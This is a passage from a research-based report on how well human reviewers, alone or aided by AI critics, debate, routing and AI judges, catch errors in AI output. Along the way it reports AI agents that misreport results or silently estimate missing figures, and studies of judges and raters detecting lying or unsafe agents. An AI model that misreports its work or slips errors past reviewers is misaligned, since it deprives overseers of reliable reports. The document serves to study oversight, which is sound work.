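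Pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question after 59% of incomplete prompts, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more, as they should, on whether the prompt was complete. Their final scores were modestly higher. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test also came only two days after the workshop, so it doesn't show whether the effects last.

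Professionals can still be misled by AI output after long training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who got error-free recommendations. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

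Warnings may be more useful when they point to particular cases. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some of the 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, saw ChatGPT's general accuracy figure and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much each one helped, but only the traffic light could show them which recommendations to check more closely, because it changed from case to case.

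### Two reviewers

Adding a second reviewer may catch more errors. The invented reviewer misses 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. If a colleague has the same rates and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the errors. The results for 1,000 outputs depend on what the organisation does when the two disagree.

| | Escaped errors (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
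| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 60 | 45 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 36 | about 88 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 84 | about 2 |

A second signature therefore helps catch errors only if one objection is enough to stop the work. The hybrid confirmation tree uses the stricter rule in the last row, so it let more of the AI's errors through.

The figure of 36% also depends on independence, which is rare. If m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

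m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each reviewer misses 60% of errors (m), both miss 36% of them when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is zero, 48% when it is 0.5, and 60% when it is 1. At a correlation of 1, the reviewers miss exactly the same errors, so the second catches nothing the first missed.

Reviewers' misses are partly correlated even when they never communicate, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the errors in a set of emissions tables are swapped digits and half are errors of definition, and that reviewers catch them at the rates Beck and colleagues found. One reviewer then misses 43.5% of the errors overall. If two reviewers' misses were independent across all errors, both would miss 19% of them (0.435 squared). But if their misses were independent only within each type, both would miss about 3% of the digit errors and 48% of the errors of definition,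 or 25% overall.

Reviewers' errors become more correlated when they start from the same AI draft. Two analysts who extract a figure from a filing separately may both make mistakes, but they will probably make different ones, and comparing their answers will reveal them. If both start from a draft with a wrong figure and a plausible explanation for it, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which data labelling errors were more systematic when people started from automated labels and more random when they worked from scratch. They warn that agreement between reviewers who saw the same AI suggestions may overstate the quality of the work.

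Showing the second reviewer the first one's approval can do similar damage. If the second reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, 54 of the original 100 go undetected, instead of 36. It is safer for both reviewers to record their verdicts before either sees the other's.

Organisations can also make reviewers less likely to miss the same errors by giving them different tasks. For the emissions tables, one person could extract the figures from the company's report without opening the AI's draft, while someone who knows the accounting rules checks the definitions.

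## What should the reviewer be shown?

Reviewers need something to check an output against, but the same information can also give them reasons to accept it. Suppose an AI-drafted brief says a company's sales were €4.6 million. The AI could add a paragraph arguing that such sales make sense in a growing market. It could write an equally good paragraph for €4.3 million, so the argument doesn't help the reviewer tell which figure is right. If the AI instead shows the line for sales in the company's accounts, the reviewer can compare the two figures in seconds.

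### Explanations that expose mistakes

Early experiments mostly found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, they asked 731 people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

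On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Following a highlighted line until it hits a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. In later experiments, people also relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check or when a right answer earned them more. This fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

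The mazes were a favourable test because the researchers made sure that the route shown with each wrong answer revealed the error. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such clue. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

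| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or links. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed much of the benefit for wrong answers.

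Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. But it makes sense that figures a reader can compare are more useful than a smooth argument.

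### Links work best when people open them

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Many people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they checked AI output at least some of the time, but they may still do little to check any particular answer.

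Links can also raise trust among people who never open them. In an experiment by Li and Aral (2025), *Human Trust in AI Search*, 4,927 US adults rated their trust in answers from an AI search engine. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that even citations picked at random from other people's questions raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because of what they found or because they were already suspicious.

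Neither of these studies measured how many errors people caught, so they don't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that good links help. But they suggest that a reviewer's trust is weak evidence of the quality of the sources. An organisation could make checking easier by displaying the cited passage beside the claim, with enough surrounding text to show whether the passage supports it.

### Marking what the AI is unsure about

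Another way to direct a reviewer's attention is to mark the parts of an output where the AI's uncertainty is highest. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each judged eight answers to difficult medical questions, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about them.

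None of the three designs made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. They accepted 88.6% of right answers and 57.3% of wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% in the group without uncertainty information. Scores for each reasoning step didn't change how often people agreed, but people who saw them opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently using the scores as a substitute for checking.

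*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating uncertainty about individual passages, warns that shading uncertain passages may increase agreement because readers assume that someone has checked the unshaded text. Some methods generate several answers and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. If the model repeats a false claim every time, the claim gets a low uncertainty score and stays unmarked, so the errors that a reviewer most needs help with may look safest.

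Marking uncertainty can also lower people's trust in all of the output. In Li and Aral's experiment, colour-coding the AI's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low. Reviewers could use such marks to decide what to check first, but they would still need to check a minimum amount of the unmarked text.

### Explanations that readers can step through

Presenting the same reasoning in smaller steps seems to help people find mistakes in simple arithmetic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check AI solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays with a summary of the problem, a consistent colour for each quantity and buttons for stepping through the solution. One display looked like computer code and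 another like a diagram with arrows.

Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with the interactive displays. But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored higher, at 90%. Students also had to identify the faulty step, which is harder to guess, and they did clearly better at this with the diagram (85.2%) than with text (66.1%).

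Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. It also can't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the colours or the summary. Zhou and colleagues give exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time taken, which is probably a copying mistake. The displays may suit a calculation, where every step follows from the last, better than a market analysis, where the main weakness could be a source the AI never looked at.

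### Reviewing what an agent did

An AI agent that browses the web may take dozens of steps before giving an answer. Its reviewer usually gets a trace, the record of steps, sources and reasoning that the agent shows. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these traces, run by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent called Magentic-UI.

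In the first study, people used the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Participants found the trace's lengthy text and many screenshots repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a pizza order, but the basket contained only two.

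The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a text summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They reviewed different tasks with each summary, so easier tasks might explain some of the gap. The specification also took longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task.

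When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price. Others accepted wrong answers because they found supporting evidence for everything they had thought to check. But reviewers couldn't ignore the process, since some used it to notice a missing step, and some felt lost when the specification separated the evidence from the order of events.

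For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore attached the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace, and half the answers were wrong.

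| | Original trace | Redesigned display | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the new one. The redesign made successful checks faster but didn't help people catch more errors. When people missed an error, they were also more confident in the wrong verdict, which could make them less likely to ask for a second opinion.

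The ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. One participant complained that the tick made the system look "100% confident". Participants liked the list of assumptions, and several wanted to see more of what the agent hadn't done, such as information it had failed to find. A record of assumptions and omissions gives a reviewer reasons to doubt an answer, which a list of completed steps rarely does.

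### How much 12 people can tell us

Hedges' g expresses a difference in terms of how much the results vary:

g = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples.

The average times for catching errors differed by 41 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, which gives a g of −0.65 after the correction. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that about 74% of successful checks with the original trace took longer than the average successful check with the new display.

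With so few people, the true effects could be very different. The 95% confidence interval for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which allows for anything from a very large saving to a slight slowdown. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, ranges from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for confidence after a missed error, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats verdicts as independent even when they came from the same person.

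Only a much larger study could show whether the display improves the catch rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, researchers would need about 375 wrong answers per display, even if all the verdicts were independent. This study had 24. The study is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes reviewers make than of how well the new display works. Participants could also use a browser to redo the tasks, which may have hidden a benefit for people who would normally check less.

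### Turning a draft into a list of claims

An organisation could go further and remove the persuasive writing altogether, giving the reviewer a neutral list of claims with the evidence for each. Suppose an AI system drafts this invented paragraph:

> Customers have embraced the new website, and the results speak for themselves. Sales surged by an impressive 15% in 2025, from €4.0 million to €4.6 million, leaving the company perfectly placed to expand abroad.

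The arithmetic is right, so nothing looks wrong. The list puts each claim next to what the company's accounts show.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Sales in 2024 were €4.0 million. | Accounts for 2024: €4.0 million |
| Sales in 2025 were €4.6 million. | Accounts for 2025: €4.3 million |
| Sales rose by 15% from 2024 to 2025. | Calculated from the accounts: 7.5% |
| The new website caused the rise. | None supplied |
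| The company is ready to expand abroad. | None supplied; this is a judgement |

The wrong figure is now easy to see, and so is the lack of evidence that the website increased sales. The table has no ticks or scores, so the reviewer has to compare the columns.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a way to automate the first column. A language model splits each sentence into single claims and replaces words such as "it" with names. It then restores missing links of time, cause or comparison, adds necessary background, and checks that each claim is specific enough to verify. The links matter because the draft only implies that the website caused the growth, so a list of its literal statements would omit that claim.

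Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors with such a list than with the original draft. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents a working tool that splits a text into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. The tool identified factual errors better than earlier automatic methods, but the evaluation involved no human reviewers. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a test with only five people. The test compared two ways of showing evidence for claims that were already separate, so it did not examine whether splitting up a draft helps.

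The list can also introduce mistakes. Boonsanong and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their tool and traced 16 to poor evidence, 8 to badly worded claims and 6 to faulty judgement of the evidence. Their tool also colours a sentence green when at least 60% of the evidence supports it, so a sentence can be green even if two of its five sources don't support it. Reviewers might treat this colour like a green tick. Copying the evidence for the sales figures directly from the accounts would be safer than letting the AI restate it.

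Even a perfect list wouldn't show what the draft leaves out, such as the fact that all the growth came from a single order that won't recur. The list also removes clumsy wording that might have warned a reviewer about a weak draft. It can also become very long. The 34-word paragraph above produced five rows, and at that rate an 8,000-word report would produce more than 1,000. An organisation would probably have to limit the list to the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

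## Can another AI help the reviewer without replacing the reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer with a thousand claims to check could ask a second AI system to look for errors. This helps if the system finds errors that the reviewer would have missed and the reviewer still catches the ones the system misses. The second condition is harder to meet, because people who see an AI's answer tend to agree with it.

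### Why people and models might correct each other

If people and models make different mistakes, a team of both could do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that any well-designed form of AI assistance should achieve it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much there is to gain. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items with known answers. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. At least three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

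| | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always picked the right answer when either people or the model had it would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. This is a ceiling, because picking perfectly requires already knowing the answers. If people and the model made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 13% of items and the ceiling would be 87%. The actual ceiling is lower because some items are hard for both.

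Pairing two models offers less than pairing a person with a model. The correlation between Sonnet's mistakes and those of Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. If the right answer were always chosen whenever either member of a pair had it, two models would score 74.9% on the test items, while a person paired with either model would score 78% to 79%. This is a reason to keep a person at the checkpoint even when the person is less accurate than the AI.

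### Five ways to combine a person with a model

- *Critic*: a second model lists possible faults in the output and attaches each to a quoted passage. The reviewer decides which faults are real.
- *Debate*: two models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds. The reviewer reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right.
- *Candidate answers*: the model gives its two or three likeliest answers with a short reason for each. The reviewer chooses one or writes another.
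- *Divided subtasks*: the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers the ones it is confident about, and leaves the rest to the reviewer. It then combines all the answers.
- *Routing*: a rule decides whether to use the person's answer or the model's, usually based on how confident the model is.

### Fewer corrections at about the same accuracy

Shi and colleagues tested candidate answers from Sonnet and a breakdown of the question into subtasks from Gemini. To avoid known problems with both, they showed Sonnet's three candidates in random order without confidence scores, and had Gemini explain how each subtask related to the overall question. The random order and missing scores were meant to keep people from simply deferring to Sonnet's top-scoring answer.

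| Human accuracy | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Divided subtasks (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 items. People without help got 127 of these right, but people shown candidate answers got only about 71. On the items Sonnet got right, people shown candidate answers got about 48 more right than people without help, so the total hardly changed. Someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would score about 72% with assistance, down from 78% without it.

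People without help recognised 89.7% of dangerous agent plans as unsafe, compared with 81.2% for people given candidate answers and 84.9% for people given subtasks. People with help also wrongly flagged fewer safe plans.

People rarely used the alternatives in the candidate list. On the lie detection items, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The subtasks also often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

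Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They ran each condition as a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the agent plans without help, and they may have been unusually good at it. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model. "The model got it wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own, which wasn't always the answer people saw. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers, probably in part because the assistant couldn't search the web.

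The fall in corrections is large and appears with both methods, so it probably isn't explained only by who took part. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with a milder result. People saw two candidate answers on items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the help didn't reduce corrections but didn't clearly increase them either.

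Xu and colleagues also found that subtasks helped with searching for facts and reading long texts but did not improve accuracy on the three deception datasets. When people had to judge whether an AI was being deceptive in a conversation, the model split up the conversation's topic instead of the judgement. It turned one conversation about gardening into a set of questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

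### When routing works

Routing some items to people improves on the model alone only if people are more accurate than the model on those items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

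The models' stated confidence was too weak a guide to whether their answers were right. When one answer was right and another wrong, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance is 50%. Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and predict whether a person or an AI would do better. Following its predictions was no better on average than always using the AI.

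Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a single task. They built an AI system that searched the web to check sentences from Gemini's answers, and measured its confidence by how much 50 attempts agreed. Across all 1,918 sentences, the system was right 87.7% of the time and the majority of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, although a range of thresholds worked.

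Xu and colleagues' raters were less accurate than the model on the items where it was least confident. The raters were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so handing all those items to people would have lowered accuracy. Across the whole test set, the best routing rule added only 0.4 points.

Routing is easier when the second judge is reliably stronger. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a cheap AI judge to compare pairs of answers and passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the price. But the cheap judge's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, so persuasive errors are more likely to get past this kind of filter.

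Routing also leaves confident errors unreviewed. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their system made about 236 mistakes, of which about 125 were in sentences that no person would see. Even perfect reviewers could have caught fewer than half of the mistakes. An organisation that uses routing would need to send reviewers some of the confident cases too.

### Critics find faults and invent some

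An AI critic gives the reviewer reasons to reject an output, so trusting it too much causes different mistakes from trusting an ordinary assistant too much. In the best-known early test, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written.

To produce training data, paid programmers planted subtle bugs in code and described each one as if they had found it during a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the critic on those ratings. Because the raters knew where a bug was, they could more easily tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded good. This partly avoids training a model to persuade people who can't see the error.

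CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. In a test on naturally occurring bugs, people who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. These assisted reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial bugs. People often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove its false alarms.

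A more thorough critic tends to produce more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues generated several critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which pointed out more real problems but also more invented ones. An organisation can set the bonus according to how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms.

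McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms, since these answers had no planted errors to check them against.

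AI critiques also helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, according to earlier research cited in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). But sharing a critique may make reviewers more likely to miss the same errors, as sharing a draft does. In a small test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers' scores varied more (3, 6, 6 and 8), though one paper can't establish a pattern.

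### Debate gives the reviewer the other side

The idea of AI debate dates from 2018. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when an opponent is looking for the flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results in earlier work. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories in 2022. Debate helped in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and more persuasive debaters then made judges more accurate. Without this difference in access, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

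Two later experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser who argued for a randomly chosen side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about Covid-19. Across all their experiments, Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. The table gives people's accuracy before and after they heard the arguments.

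| | One adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The single adviser was designed to be wrong half the time, so these averages understate how useful a normally reliable assistant would be. The cases where the adviser was wrong matter most for the catch rate. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, a wrong adviser argued against someone who had started with the right answer, and only 49.3% of those people kept it. Among people with mainstream views on Covid-19, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

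A more capable adviser may do more damage when it argues for the wrong side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which judges agreed more with stronger single advisers and so became less accurate.

Carro and colleagues' result is less certain. Going by their percentages, 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement is real, but the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several people's separate verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

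AI judges didn't benefit as reliably from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall wasn't statistically significant. A debate format that helps an organisation's human reviewers may therefore not work with an AI in their place.

### AI judges tested with planted faults

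An organisation can test an AI critic or judge on deliberately planted errors before giving it to reviewers. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran such a test using AI agents that worked with simulated hospital records. Ghafouri copied correct agent runs and put one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six AI judges then assessed 416 faulty runs and the correct originals.

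Ghafouri scored each judge by its catch rate minus its false alarm rate, so a judge gained nothing by calling every run unsafe. The table includes only errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, but its false alarm figures cover all correct runs.

| What the judges saw | Catch rate minus false alarm rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
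| Agent's actions as well | 46 points | 39% |
| Hospital records as well | 81 points | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning as well | 81 points | 6% |

With only the final answer, the judges couldn't tell the faulty runs from correct ones, because they looked identical. Seeing the hospital records helped a lot, but seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall. It made detection worse for results the agent had misreported, which were the hardest errors to catch. In a sample of 40 runs that judges had passed as safe, nine of the written explanations mentioned that a value contradicted the record.

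Adding more AI judges helped little because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together scored about 85 points, compared with 81 for the best one alone. Adding a fixed set of rules helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the faults and the rules caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The rules could compare a reported value with the record, so they caught many of the misreported results that the judges missed.

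Some of this advantage comes from the study's design. Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because they passed the same rules, so the rules couldn't raise false alarms on them, as they might on real work. If only one run in a hundred were faulty, about three quarters of the best judge's warnings would be false, and reviewers might start to ignore them. The study involved no human reviewers, so it can't show how they would respond.

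### Evidence to check or an answer to adopt

Jain and colleagues compared the effects of showing people different parts of an AI assistant's work. They divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistant, and the others saw various combinations of its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, or two opposing cases. The comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

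Seeing search results with quoted evidence, but not the assistant's verdict, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no clear harm. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Seeing two opposing cases made no significant difference whether the assistant was right or wrong, perhaps because this debate had only one round.

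When Jain and colleagues settled the uncertain sentences by majority verdict from people who had seen the evidence, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, since some of these raters had done the task before. In a later round, the same combination reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. In that round, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full analysis with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help that is useful to new reviewers may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

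The safest help seems to be evidence that the reviewer can compare with the output, such as quoted sources or the original records. Longer debates are promising, at least compared with a single adviser, but the results are less consistent. Candidate answers, subtasks the model has already filled in, and verdicts with reasons tend to make reviewers agree with the model more often, which helps only when the model is right.

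AI critics can help reviewers catch more faults even if reviewers trust them too much, because agreeing with a critic means rejecting the work. But a reviewer who relies entirely on the critic will miss whatever it misses, and may take an empty list as approval. To exercise their own judgement, reviewers could note the faults they find before opening the critic's list. For a brief with figures from company filings, a model could then find the relevant passages and a simple program could compare the numbers, while the reviewer decides whether the passages support the conclusions.

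## Do checkpoints catch errors in real workplaces?

Employers usually learn that a reviewer missed an error only if it causes trouble. Most workplace studies therefore measure something easier than the share of errors caught, such as how often programmers undo a change or how experts grade the finished work. Breast screening is the main exception, because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed.

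### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for AI to be used to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

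The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It made up most of the difference with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests the team produced at first, it later produced 3,100. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 110 to about 990. Human reviewers didn't put in less effort overall. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many others. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show this.

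He and colleagues looked for signs of damage in reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it reveals little about errors that got past review. A programmer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is better than repairing it. An undiscovered security hole or a wrong total in a report that few customers open leads to no revert. The measure also doesn't show whether AI wrote the reverted changes. Although the share of reverts fell, their number grew. Developers' reverts rose 1.4-fold with AI use, while their pull requests as a whole rose 1.8-fold.

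Bug fixes rose faster, by 2.6 times. He and colleagues had no records of reported bugs, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. That is mildly reassuring, although a fix in the same place may be unrelated to the earlier change.

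Even a full count of the errors that got past review wouldn't show what share of errors reviewers catch. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of all changes get through with faults. The result is the same if 4% are faulty and reviewers catch half. So quality could have held up because AI wrote better code, because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the missing human reviews had never caught much.

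Data on defects would help separate these explanations, but He and colleagues had none, nor any on outages or how hard the code is to maintain. The research they cite on code quality is mixed. Open-source projects that adopted an AI coding tool had more complex code afterwards, while a controlled experiment found no evidence that code written with AI was harder for other developers to build on.

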